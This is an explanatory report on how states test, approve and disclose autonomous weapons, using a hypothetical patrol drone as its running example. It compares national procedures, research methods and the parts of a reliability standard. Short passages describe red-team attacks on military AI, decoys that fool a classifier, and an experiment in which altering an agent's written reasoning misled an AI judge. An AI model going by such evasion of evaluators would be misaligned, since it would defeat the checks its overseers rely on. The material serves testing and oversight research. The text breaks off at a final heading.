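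JSP 936 gives project teams duties based on five ethical principles that the UK Ministry of Defence adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reduction of bias and harm, and reliability. Each major part of the ministry appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how that part applies the policy. Teams assess a project's ethical risks and update the assessment as the system changes. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

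For the patrol drone, the supplier and the project team would do most of the testing, and the service that will use it would run trials. The Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator inside the ministry, sets the flight-safety rules. Military lawyers carry out the legal review. Several people can delay the drone's approval, including the person who must accept the safety risk, but Britain has no direct equivalent of the three American signatures for autonomous weapons.

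That partly reflects a choice about definitions. In 2022 the ministry promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. A House of Lords committee recommended in 2023 that the government adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, but the government declined. Without one, it is hard to say whether the patrol drone is a weapon that Britain has said it does not intend to develop. A commander chooses the drone's area and hours, which might be appropriate human involvement in an empty desert but not in a town.

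The defence secretary can set aside parts of safety law, but only for national security and only when essential to maintain operational capability. Ministry policy is still to keep outcomes as close as reasonably practicable to those the law would have required. This goes further than the American waiver, which does not specify what should replace a waived review. The ministry publishes JSP 936 and its safety standards, but not its legal reviews of individual weapons.

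### NATO and Australia

NATO leaves weapons approval to its members, but its 2021 AI strategy contains six principles of responsible use, including reliability, governability, and explainability and traceability. Under the reliability principle, AI should have explicit, well-defined uses, and members should test its safety, security and robustness within those uses throughout its life. The American directive states this principle in almost the same words.

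In February 2023, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard to help companies and institutions show that new AI projects comply with international law and NATO's principles. The board hoped to finish it by the end of that year. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 still listed an alliance-wide system for testing and verifying AI as something to establish. A shared certificate would be useful to an ally buying the patrol drone, provided it listed the version, the operating conditions and the number of trials, but without these details it would mostly show that the developers had considered the principles.

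Australia described its checks to the CCW expert group in 2019 as a "system of control". Under this system, control over an autonomous weapon begins with law and design and continues through testing, training, orders for its use and evaluation afterwards, so no single person in the loop has to provide all of it. Australia is a party to Additional Protocol I, so a weapon also needs a legal review before it enters service. The 2019 paper does not give a failure rate or explain who could waive a step. Detailed procedures were slow to follow, at least for AI targeting. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, offers five draft procedures for units because official doctrine does not yet include any.

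### India, China and Ukraine

India launched its framework for Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) in October 2024. It covers reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy, and gives developers and evaluators criteria for judging a system according to its risk. The chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, said that systems should resist enemy attack as well as function as intended. The framework supplements ordinary procurement, in which the armed services test systems in field trials and can reject those that fail. Under the 2020 procurement rules, deviations from the procedure went to the Defence Acquisition Council, which the defence minister chairs.

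China gave its criteria for unacceptable autonomous weapons in a 2022 paper for the CCW expert group. Such a weapon is lethal, operates without human control throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of conditions or targets, and learns in ways that go beyond human expectations. The paper appears to require all five features together, in which case almost no weapon would meet the definition. The patrol drone is lethal, but it stops after two hours, distinguishes between targets, however imperfectly, and does not learn in flight. With an abort button, it would fit the definition even less.

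The same paper says that acceptable autonomous weapons should be secure, reliable and manageable, and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. The patrol drone without an abort button is therefore not clearly acceptable either, and falls between the two categories. Chinese state media reported in 2022 that new regulations on testing military equipment had taken effect. But the paper does not explain who would test an autonomous weapon or who could reject it, so outsiders cannot tell how the criteria affect approval.

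Ukraine has had to approve new weapons while at war. Developers submit a system to the Defence Ministry, which gives it a supply code and authorises its use in a process called codification. Wartime rules have in many cases shortened this process from a year or more to weeks. Brave1, a government body set up in 2023, connects developers with funding, test ranges and combat units, and in 2025 it began inviting foreign companies to have their weapons tested at the front. The ministry regularly announces systems it has authorised, usually without test results. Volunteers also supply drones directly to units, so a weapon may be used in combat before any official has examined it.

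In Ukraine, combat units can reject a drone by ordering a different one. Under a 2025 scheme, units earn points for strikes confirmed on video and exchange the points for equipment. This quickly exposes drones that lose their link or miss tanks, but it is much less likely to expose drones that sometimes attack the wrong vehicle, because units earn no points for video of those attacks. Ukraine's method therefore gives better evidence of effectiveness than of safety for civilians.

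| Country | Who tests | Who can refuse | Who can waive checks | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The services; the chief operational tester oversees major programmes | Any of three senior officials, unless the weapon is exempt | Deputy secretary of defence, for senior reviews only | The 2023 directive, but not individual reviews |
| Britain | Supplier, project team and service | Officials who approve the project or accept its risk | Defence secretary, for some safety law | JSP 936 and safety standards, but not legal reviews |
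| Australia | Defence department and services | Defence officials, after legal review | The 2019 paper does not say | An outline of the system of control |
| India | The services, in field trials | The services and the Defence Acquisition Council | Defence Acquisition Council, under the 2020 rules | Principles of the ETAI framework |
| China | The military test system | The 2022 paper does not say | The 2022 paper does not say | Criteria for unacceptable weapons |
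| Ukraine | Developers, the ministry and combat units | The ministry; units can choose another system | The government has shortened checks by wartime rules | Names of many authorised systems |

### How much delay is worth accepting

Announcing the new command in September 2026, Hegseth said that war was changing faster than "the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The argument for faster approval is strongest for weapons that protect people. If enemy drones kill soldiers every week, keeping a counter-drone gun in a warehouse until it is approved leads to deaths that test reports don't record. Long tests can also produce outdated results. If an enemy changes its decoys every month, a year-long trial measures how the weapon performed against decoys no longer in use.

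If a weapon has a chance p of containing a serious hidden flaw that would kill H people, a test lasting t months might have a chance d of finding that flaw. The weapon would save L lives in each month of use. Ignoring other effects, delaying the weapon for the test saves lives overall if p × d × H is greater than L × t.

Suppose a counter-drone gun at one base would save one life a month and testing it takes three months, so three lives would be lost by waiting. The gun has a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw that would kill 20 people, and the test has a 60 per cent chance of finding such a flaw. Testing would save 0.1 × 0.6 × 20 = 1.2 lives on average, fewer than the three lost by waiting, so the army should field the gun now. If a thousand patrol drones share a classifier, a flaw in it could easily kill 200 people before anyone corrected it. With the other figures unchanged, testing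 would save 12 lives on average, so the army should test the drones first.

The calculation gives every life equal weight, but a defence ministry may not, because delays often kill its own soldiers while flaws may kill foreign civilians. The figures for p and d are also guesses, usually made by people who want the weapon. A developer can make almost any test look too slow by putting the chance of a flaw at 1 per cent instead of 10.

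Independent testers are useful partly because they have less reason to make that guess. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, after operational tests showed that it added little to the weapons the Army already had. The Army had wanted the gun for years and had already begun to buy it. Independent testers also make mistakes, and they can become overcautious because people blame them for missing flaws but rarely for causing delays. This is a reason to require them to estimate the harm from delay as well as the risk of a flaw.

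An army can partly reconcile speed with independent testing. It could temporarily approve the patrol drone for empty desert where enemy armour is a serious threat, which would keep much of the benefit of early use and lower H. Meanwhile, testers from outside the programme could run trials over mixed traffic. The approval would expire on a fixed date, and the drones would fly near towns only after those testers had reported. Most of the delay would then fall on the missions where a hidden flaw could kill the most civilians.

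## Methods for comparing national practices

Anyone comparing countries has to decide whether to measure what a state says, what its rules require, or what outsiders can show it has done. These can differ, since a government may claim to test its weapons well without having a rule that requires it, or may have a strict rule that its officials ignore. A defence ministry's announcement that it tests its patrol drones rigorously is a statement. A regulation that demands 299 flights without a failure before fielding is a requirement. A test report giving the date, place and result of each flight is evidence of what the ministry did. Most published comparisons cover statements and rules, because few armed forces release their test reports.

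### Asking governments

In February 2024, the United Nations asked all its member and observer states for their views on autonomous weapons. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2024) prints the replies that arrived by 25 May, with a summary. *Overview of submissions to the United Nations Secretary-General pursuant to Resolution 78/241* (Stop Killer Robots, 2024) counts 91 replies, including 58 from states, groups of states or intergovernmental bodies. Stop Killer Robots attributes 49 of those 58 to individual states, while Human Rights Watch (2024) says the 58 came from more than 73 countries. The number of participating states therefore depends on how a researcher counts joint replies.

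The states suggested testing, legal reviews, training and "predictability, reliability and explainability" as ways to keep weapons under human control. But the United Nations had asked for views, so no government had to describe a test or supply a document. The summary often attributes a point to "several States" without naming them. The individual replies printed include none from Ukraine or Türkiye, which have recent experience with armed drones.

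A second round, in 2025, covered military AI other than autonomous weapons, as Stop Killer Robots noted in its submission. The armed patrol drone falls under the first round and the unarmed version under the second, so a researcher who reads submissions from only one round could miss part of a government's policy on a classifier used in both drones.

Giving states the same questionnaire makes their answers easier to compare. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), used one in *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* to describe how nine countries conduct legal weapons reviews: Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. The entries cover who carries out a review, what evidence the reviewers use and, in most cases, who may see the result.

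The procedures differ even though the states share the same treaty duty. Belgian and Swedish reviewers only give advice, while the Dutch defence minister's decision binds the armed forces. Britain has a fast track for legal reviews, but the United States does not, even for urgent weapons purchases. German reviewers normally receive a statement of the weapon's reliability, which is the closest any of these procedures comes to requiring a failure rate. A few answers also include some details of practice. Sweden reviews two or three weapons a year, and Dutch reviewers have approved very few weapons without conditions.

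The main weakness of SIPRI's compendium is that it relies on what governments told SIPRI, which did not examine completed reviews. The answers also go out of date quickly. The American entry describes a policy that would limit US forces after 2018 to cluster munitions that leave no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. The Pentagon dropped that deadline on 30 November 2017, just before the compendium came out.

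Officials may speak more frankly in private. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015) draws on a closed SIPRI seminar with officials from France, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Participants could use what they heard but could not reveal who had said it. A closed seminar is a good way to collect advice on reviewing autonomous weapons, but readers cannot use this one to compare the six countries.

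### Reading the rules

Researchers can also read the rules themselves. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of independent experts funded by the German foreign ministry, did this for the United States, Russia, China, Japan, and Germany together with the European Union. Its researchers read only unclassified laws, policies, official statements and news reports, in the countries' own languages.

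iPRAW's *Focus on National Regulations on LAWS and Military AI* (2021) concludes that few rules dealt directly with autonomous weapons. The German and Japanese AI strategies concentrated on civilian uses, and the five cases differed greatly in how thoroughly they had organised weapons reviews. In China, the researchers found regulations on testing military equipment and on software quality, but none that mentioned Article 36. Several Chinese regulations are classified, so the researchers could not tell whether such a rule exists. The correct entry for China in a comparative table would be "unknown", although a hurried reader might write "no".

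A comparison of rules can also rely on a government's own account of what it does. For Russia, iPRAW cites a federal law and a technical standard, but it takes part of its description of how testers assess prototypes from a paper that Russia submitted in Geneva. Even a clear rule is poor evidence that officials follow it. The American directive had required rigorous testing of autonomous weapons since 2012, but a 2019 study ordered by Congress and quoted by iPRAW found that the testing of AI was "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications".

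Databases extend this method to many more documents. AGORA, run by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, collects AI laws and policies. Its editors tag each text by the risks and remedies it covers, so users can search for texts on a particular topic, such as testing. UNIDIR's AI Policy Portal arranges national documents by country, which helps researchers find the originals.

Tagging adds its own errors. AGORA's entry for the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has seven tags for risks and ten for governance strategies, none of which a second editor has checked yet. According to the entry's summary, also unchecked, the directive requires that humans be able to intervene if a weapon begins to operate in unintended ways. The directive itself is less demanding. It requires clear procedures for switching functions off, and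 its AI principles call for the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behavior, but it also allows autonomous weapons that no operator supervises.

A second editor would help, though the rate of agreement between editors can make their judgments look more consistent than they are. Suppose two editors each read the same 100 policies and mark the ones that require an independent tester. Each marks ten, but only five of those are the same, so they agree on 90 of the 100 policies. Editors who marked ten policies at random would agree on about 82 (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), mostly policies that neither marked. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44 out of 1.

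### Counting weapons and studying their crews

Inventories start from weapons rather than documents. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) catalogues the purpose, users, development status and autonomous functions of 381 weapons and unarmed military robots from 12 countries, assessing autonomy separately for each function.

The dataset describes the situation in April 2017, and SIPRI called it non-comprehensive. SIPRI found that the United States had the "most visible" research effort, which may partly reflect how much the country publishes. PAX's *Where to draw the line* lists mostly Western weapons and explains that systems from countries such as China and Russia are harder to investigate. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) reports a greater presence of producers from China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe. Some of that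 growth could be due to more publicity rather than more production, and an inventory based on public sources cannot easily separate the two.

No one appears to have updated SIPRI's full dataset, but the later *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) describes 24 loitering munitions, a type of drone that circles an area before diving into a target. Watts and Bode used manufacturers' brochures, ministry press releases, news reports, older catalogues and social media. They warn that they never saw the weapons being tested, that their sources use "autonomy" vaguely and sometimes contradict one another, and that they cannot know whether armed forces have fielded the autonomous features.

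A yes or no is not enough for some entries. The Mini Harpy, a newer relative of the Harpy, can reportedly attack on its own when it homes in on a radar, but an operator guides it when it uses its camera against a target that is not transmitting. The inventory could also miss software updates. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukrainian companies train small models that they can quickly retrain as battlefield conditions change. A drone's targeting software could change completely while its name and airframe stayed the same.

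An inventory shows at most what a weapon can do, so researchers have to study the crews to learn how people use it. In *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) compare the positions and practices of China, Russia and the United States. They argue that the way armed forces design and operate weapons gradually changes what those forces consider an acceptable amount of human control, even if no government announces the change. Their evidence includes detailed studies of air defence, which found that automation had made the operator's job smaller but more complicated. For meaningful control, operators need to know how the system picks targets, understand the situation around them and be able to question the system's output. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide and an incomplete picture of the airspace.

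Testing how operators behave can reveal problems that don't appear in written rules. In its reply to the United Nations, the State of Palestine warned of "nominal human input", such as pressing a button without considering anything that could change the outcome. Suppose a semi-autonomous patrol drone needs an operator's approval before every attack. If 50 of 500 proposed targets were decoys secretly added by testers, and the operators approved all 500, their approval would be nominal whatever the manual required.

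Researchers rarely get access to records like these. In March 2021, a United Nations panel reported that Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya, apparently without direct human control. The head of the Turkish company that makes the drones replied that they cannot select and attack a target unless an operator pushes a button. Bode and colleagues say it is difficult to verify which account is right. The best records usually come from accident inquiries, so researchers learn more about how crews fail than about how often they fail.

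### Official audits

Government auditors have better access. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) learned from officials on ten Pentagon AI projects that the requirements for four of the projects did not align with the department's AI tenets. A search of published rules could not have revealed this.

Even if GAO had chosen its sample of only ten projects at random, a result of four out of ten would be compatible with anything from about 12 to 74 per cent of all projects, at 95 per cent confidence. Auditors also generally measure a government against its own rules, so a country with weak rules can get a clean report. Few countries have auditors who both examine military AI and publish what they find.

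### Six questions for the United States and Britain

A small comparison shows how much the choice of evidence matters. It checks whether each country has a published policy, mandatory tests, an independent tester, a legal review, defined limits on waivers, and incident reporting. The evidence for statements is each government's 2024 reply as printed by the United Nations, and for rules it is mainly the national policies already described. A country gets credit for conduct only if the public can see that it applied the measure to a weapon that can select and engage targets. "Yes" counts as one point and "partly" as half a point.

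| | US says | UK says | US rules | UK rules | US shown | UK shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mandatory tests | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Independent tester | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Legal review | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Limits on waivers | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Incident reporting | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
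| Points out of six | 1 | 4 | 5½ | 4 | 1½ | ½ |

Britain scores highest on statements because its reply mentions field testing, the Article 36 duty and reporting mechanisms. The American reply names Directive 3000.09 without describing its requirements, and gives more space to how existing law applies. The United States also submitted a longer version, which might score higher.

The order reverses on rules, where the United States scores higher than Britain. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, each American military department must have an independent agency for operational tests, whereas the British ministry may commission independent tests but does not have to. Both countries get half a point for incident reporting. American forces must report suspected violations of the law of war, and British forces must report air safety incidents, but neither duty clearly covers a drone that hits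 a lorry because of a classification error.

There is little evidence of what either the United States or Britain does in practice. The Pentagon's chief operational tester publishes an annual report with some findings on systems such as Aegis, a naval air defence system, which earns the United States half a point for tests and half a point for an independent tester. Each country also gets half a point for incidents because of what it published about the Patriot shootings. The Pentagon released a summary of its own system's performance, and Britain released its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, although the weapon was American. If the comparison counted only newly developed autonomous weapons, both countries would score zero, because neither has published a test report, legal review or approval for one.

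A ranking that put Britain first could therefore be as accurate as one that put the United States first. A useful ranking would specify the type of evidence used and show the individual answers, because a total score gives a published policy the same weight as an independent tester.

### Secrecy, open states and translation

Secrecy affects evidence of states' conduct more than other kinds of evidence. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that American legal reviews are classified. Belgian reviews are unclassified, but only officials who need them have access. Sweden lets the public request unclassified documents. A researcher might therefore find more evidence of Swedish reviews than of American ones even if American lawyers reviewed every weapon more thoroughly.

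Open states can also look worse than closed ones. US auditors publish the Pentagon's failings, so outsiders can show that some projects did not follow policy. A country without such auditors has no comparable failings on record. A fair table needs separate entries for "shown to have failed" and "no evidence", and researchers who score both as zero should disclose that.

The choice of states is another source of error. All nine countries in SIPRI's compendium have some way of reviewing weapons. Eight of them are parties to Additional Protocol I, but they make up less than 5 per cent of its more than 170 parties. Boulanin wrote in 2015 that the vast majority of states had no review procedure, so the nine are useful as models but not representative of other states.

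Translation can erase distinctions that matter for testing. Spanish *seguridad*, Russian *bezopasnost* and Chinese *anquan* can each mean either safety or security. A Chinese rule that requires a weapon to be *anquan* might refer to accidental harm, enemy interference or both, and the translator's choice may determine how a database tags it. iPRAW reduced this risk by using researchers who could read the originals. Similar problems arise within English. Britain's reply to the United Nations calls for "meaningful human control", a term the United States says it does not use in its policies. A keyword search for "human control" could find the British position but miss the American requirement for human judgement.

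### How aviation and nuclear power review one another

Civil aviation has a much stronger system. Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has audited national aviation regulators. Its auditors ask every country the same questions, such as whether the law gives inspectors enough power and whether the regulator has enough qualified staff. ICAO publishes scores and can flag a "significant safety concern". It flagged Thailand in 2015, and several countries then restricted new flights by Thai airlines. Thailand re-examined its international airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017.

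International oversight of nuclear power relies more on persuasion. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, each member writes a report on its civil nuclear plants every three years. Other members read it, send written questions and discuss the answers at a meeting, but they give no scores and impose no penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can also send a team of foreign regulators to examine a national regulator that invites them. After the Chernobyl disaster, plant operators set up a separate association whose members inspect one another's plants and keep the detailed findings confidential.

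Both systems start from agreed safety standards, but no international standard sets out how to test an autonomous weapon. Both also give reviewers access to documents and people. In aviation, a country with a poor regulator can lose flights. An army with inadequate tests faces no comparable penalty abroad, except perhaps the loss of some export customers.

The most important difference is in the participants' interests. Nuclear operators want foreign reactors to be safe because an accident anywhere turns the public against nuclear power. Armies do not generally want an enemy's weapons to work well, although they have reason to worry about weapons that could attack civilians or start a war by mistake. Consistent with this, ICAO's founding treaty excludes military aircraft, and the nuclear safety convention covers only civil plants. Even nuclear disarmament depends largely on self-reporting.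 BASIC (2026), a British security think tank, points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, but no comparable mechanism assesses whether its nuclear-armed members meet their disarmament duties.

Allies are better placed to compare their practices, and they have a safety reason to do so. They fly in the same airspace, where one ally's faulty specification can kill another's crew, as happened when a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003. Two NATO members could let a few security-cleared testers examine each other's records on a system such as a patrol drone, including its failures. These reviewers might be lenient towards a friendly government, and their work would reveal nothing about Russia or China, but they would see test results that outside researchers cannot.

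### What governments could disclose

People usually object to disclosure because it helps enemies, and for some information they are clearly right. If the army published the picture of the roped tarpaulin that its classifier labels a troop carrier, an enemy could copy it the same day. Even a list of operating conditions can help, because an enemy who learns that the drone is approved only for clear air has a reason to light smoky fires.

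Some facts about an autonomous weapon are much less useful to an attacker than others. An attacker cannot tell from a failure rate of 1 in 100 which scenes cause the failures, or learn anything about a weapon's sensors from the name of the office that can refuse it. A ministry that keeps everything secret may also be hiding poor work. It would be more reasonable to have someone outside the weapon's programme judge, item by item, what an enemy could do with the information.

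Several proposals would have states share their methods but keep the results secret. Boulanin argues that testing autonomous weapons for legal review is expensive and technically difficult, so states have a strong incentive to exchange information on how to do it. According to iPRAW, Japan proposed in 2020 that the CCW's annual reports cover how states implement weapons reviews. Boulanin and Verbruggen's compendium shows that governments can describe their procedures without releasing any reviews. They also note that the United States can give a foreign buyer some information from its legal review when it exports a system.

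An army could publish who tested the patrol drone, whether the testers could block its approval, how many trials they ran, and the broad test conditions. But a state could still describe an excellent method and not follow it.

An army could use a simple technique to show that it had not relaxed its failure limit after seeing the trial results. Before the first flight, it would write its test plan and failure limit in a file, add some random text so that nobody could guess the contents, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the file would produce a different code, and it is practically impossible to work out the plan from the code. After the trials, a cleared reviewer from an ally could read the file, recalculate the code and confirm publicly that the limit had not changed. The reviewer would still need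 the flight records to check whether the army had counted every failure.

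## Research needed before a reliability standard can be set

A reviewer from an allied army may be able to confirm that a ministry followed its own test plan. Judging whether the plan was good enough is harder, because there is no agreed reliability standard to compare it with. A usable standard would have six parts, all of which need more research.

| Part | Possible entry for the patrol drone | What researchers still have to work out |
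|---|---|---|
| Function | Attack armoured vehicles and nothing else | How to turn a mission into requirements that testers can check |
| Operating conditions | Daytime, clear air, open desert, stated traffic and enemy effort | How to describe conditions that an enemy changes, and notice when they no longer hold |
| Measure | Share of flights with an attack on the wrong object | How to count near misses and the failures of groups |
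| Threshold | Below 1 in 100, at 95 per cent confidence | What rate is acceptable, and how often people err |
| Test method | 299 varied flights without a failure, plus adversarial tests | How to predict performance in scenes nobody has tested |
| Rule for updates | Replay recorded scenes, and fly again if any class gets worse | How much old evidence still counts |

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study the US Air Force requested, still describes these needs well. Its committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI and that projects relied on ad hoc methods. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) has since filled part of the gap, though it is guidance and not a directive.

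### Stating the function and choosing a measure

The National Academies committee described a "fundamental and persistent challenge" in knowing what requirements to test AI against. "Attack armoured vehicles", for example, does not mention armoured ambulances or surrendering crews. The Department of Defense recommends task-based certification, in which testers break a mission into tasks and certify the system for one task at a time, much as people earn qualifications during training. The patrol drone might first qualify to find and report vehicles, and only later to attack them over empty desert. The department warns that realistic scenarios take time to develop and that some scoring will remain subjective.

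The choice of measure also needs care, because a count of wrong strikes can miss errors made before the strike. If the drone locks on to a bus, loses it behind a wall and then destroys a tank, the count would record a success. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented test practices and concludes that testers should examine the whole sequence of steps as well as the result. It covers agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal by planning, using software tools and remembering earlier steps. It excludes simpler learned components such as the patrol drone's classifier, but its conclusion also applies to the bus example.

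Checking every step of thousands of simulated missions takes many people, so some developers use AI models as judges. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They consider such judges better suited to exploring results than to certifying a system.

### Describing conditions that an enemy changes

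Car engineers call the approved conditions, such as roads, weather and time of day, an operational design domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every driving situation and proposes modelling the domain with probabilities. For the patrol drone, engineers might estimate that 10 per cent of flights encounter dust and 20 per cent encounter low sun. If the two were independent, 2 per cent of flights, or about six of 299, would encounter both. If dust storms usually come in the late afternoon, when the sun is low, the combination is more common, and a test plan that assumes independence will include too few such flights.

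*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) would extend these domains from vehicles to AI in general and add the role of the human operator. Approval for a drone with one trained operator would then not cover an operator watching 20 drones. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025), on civilian traffic, sets separate conditions for entering, staying in and leaving a domain, each with a required level of confidence. An army could require 99 per cent confidence in a drone's position before unlocking its weapon, and lock it again if confidence falls below 95 per cent.

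Richard and colleagues note that weather, road types and speeds are relatively easy to describe, but a contested military setting is not. An enemy's decisions also have no stable probability. If decoys appear in 5 per cent of scenes this month and work well, they may appear in half of them next month. A standard could give probabilities for weather and traffic, and define the enemy by what the attackers in adversarial tests are given to work with. Researchers have no accepted way to combine the two into one reliability figure.

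The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, is studying how an enemy could attack the AI in autonomous military systems. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, researchers have not demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, so the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes the SABER programme as a single 24-month phase with four stages. In a series of realistic exercises, red teams play the enemy and attack existing autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft.

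DARPA does not appear to have published any results, and it has good reason to keep the details secret. It could still publish how many attacks that worked in the laboratory also worked in the exercises. The National Academies committee thought that many published attacks were unlikely to be practical against deployed systems, because the attacker needs unimpeded access to the model. This reasoning applies better to an aircraft that stays on a guarded base than to a cheap drone that an enemy can pick up after a crash.

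### Noticing unfamiliar conditions in use

Even a perfect description of the operating conditions is of little use unless someone notices when the drone has left them. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of the same study, treats it as certain that fielded models will meet conditions missing from their training data. The classifier's own score is a poor warning of this, since the shaded lorry scored 0.93.

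Simple sensors can measure some changes directly, such as light and altitude. To detect others, engineers can compare the classifier's internal numbers for a new picture with those for its training pictures, and treat a large difference as a sign that the new picture is unfamiliar. A runtime monitor, a simpler component that overrides the classifier outside set limits, could then lock the weapon.

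Suppose such a monitor catches 90 per cent of unfamiliar scenes and raises a false alert on 5 per cent of familiar ones. If 100 of 10,000 scenes are unfamiliar, it will catch 90, miss 10 and raise 495 false alerts. About 85 per cent of its alerts will be false. An army may accept that, because a false alert usually means only a lost chance to fire, but each of the 10 unfamiliar scenes it misses could end in a wrong strike.

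Testers cannot stage conditions that nobody has thought of, but they can leave known subjects out of a classifier's training data. They could train one classifier without pictures of snow, another without tractors and a third without smoke, then check whether the monitor flags images of the missing subject. This would show how well the monitor detects unfamiliar conditions that arise naturally. It would reveal less about enemy deception, because an attacker can design a tarpaulin that the monitor also fails to flag. The National Academies committee listed better measures of a model's uncertainty as a promising area of research for countering such attacks.

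Armies also need to get the unfamiliar pictures back to the developers. According to the National Academies, many commercial systems for updating AI assume a constant, fast data link, which forward units often lack. The patrol drone could store its pictures and deliver them after landing, but if it crashes or gets shot down, the army loses those pictures, which may be the most useful ones.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

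The National Academies committee wanted testers to evaluate each retrained model under both the old conditions and the newly observed ones. Repeating every flight would be safest, but a cheaper method may recover much of the earlier evidence.

Suppose trials showed that the old classifier mislabels fewer than 1 per cent of vehicles. Testers run both versions on recordings of 100,000 vehicles that nobody has labelled, and the versions disagree about 400. Because each version can answer only "armoured vehicle" or "not", exactly one of them is wrong in every disagreement. Inspectors look at those 400 pictures and find that the new version is wrong in 150 and the old one in 250. Where the versions agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those pictures do not change the comparison:

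new error rate = old error rate + 150/100,000 − 250/100,000

The new version's rate is therefore 0.1 percentage points lower, apart from a small sampling error, and the earlier limit of 1 per cent becomes about 0.9 per cent. The inspectors had to label 400 pictures instead of 100,000.

The method works only if the recordings resemble both the earlier trials and future missions. It cannot show what would happen if the new version steered the drone along a different path. Testers still need to compare each protected class separately. Evidence from adversarial tests carries over less well to the new version, because an enemy will look for new weaknesses in it.

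Evidence can also go out of date even when the software stays the same. The Department of Defense recommends reliability-growth models for autonomous systems, but warns that most do not account for changes in the environment. Richard and colleagues propose expiry conditions, which are specified events that make test results invalid. For the patrol drone, these might be a change of season, a new type of enemy decoy or six months without a retest. Researchers have not yet established how quickly evidence loses its value, so any fixed period would be partly a guess.

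### Human performance as the baseline

An intuitive threshold is that the patrol drone should make no more mistakes than the people who would otherwise do the job. The Department of Defense recommends applying existing human performance standards to autonomous systems, but acknowledges that relevant standards may not exist. The tools it plans to provide for this method are still in development.

Public data on human error in targeting are poor. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the roughly 150 Americans who died in combat, but that figure doesn't show how often a decision to fire was mistaken. There is also no single human error rate, because people make these decisions under different conditions. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide, whereas the Americans who ordered a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 had followed a car for hours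 and still killed ten civilians.

Researchers could measure a baseline by showing soldiers and the drone the same recorded scenes, with the same information and time limits. If soldiers err in 2 per cent of scenes and the drone in 1 per cent, a study would need about 1,800 scenes for each to have an 80 per cent chance of showing the difference with 95 per cent confidence. Soldiers in a laboratory do not face the fear and fatigue of combat, so they would probably make fewer errors than in the field.

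Military experiments could collect some of these data. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) describes a two-week US Air Force trial of AI for battle management in May 2026. The officer in charge reported faster decisions and said that data analysis was continuing. The organisers of such a trial could also hide known civilian vehicles among the targets and report how often people made mistakes with and without the software.

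Even a good human baseline would not be enough to set the reliability threshold. Suppose soldiers would make 100 strikes with a 2 per cent error rate, and drones are cheap enough for an army to make 400 with a 1 per cent rate. Wrong strikes would rise from two to four, even though the error rate halves. The fairest comparison may also be with a soldier using the drone's camera, not a soldier alone. Human performance therefore works best as a minimum that a weapon has to beat, with a separate limit on total harm. Scientists can estimate that harm, but a government has to decide how much to accept.

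### Measuring groups of interacting systems

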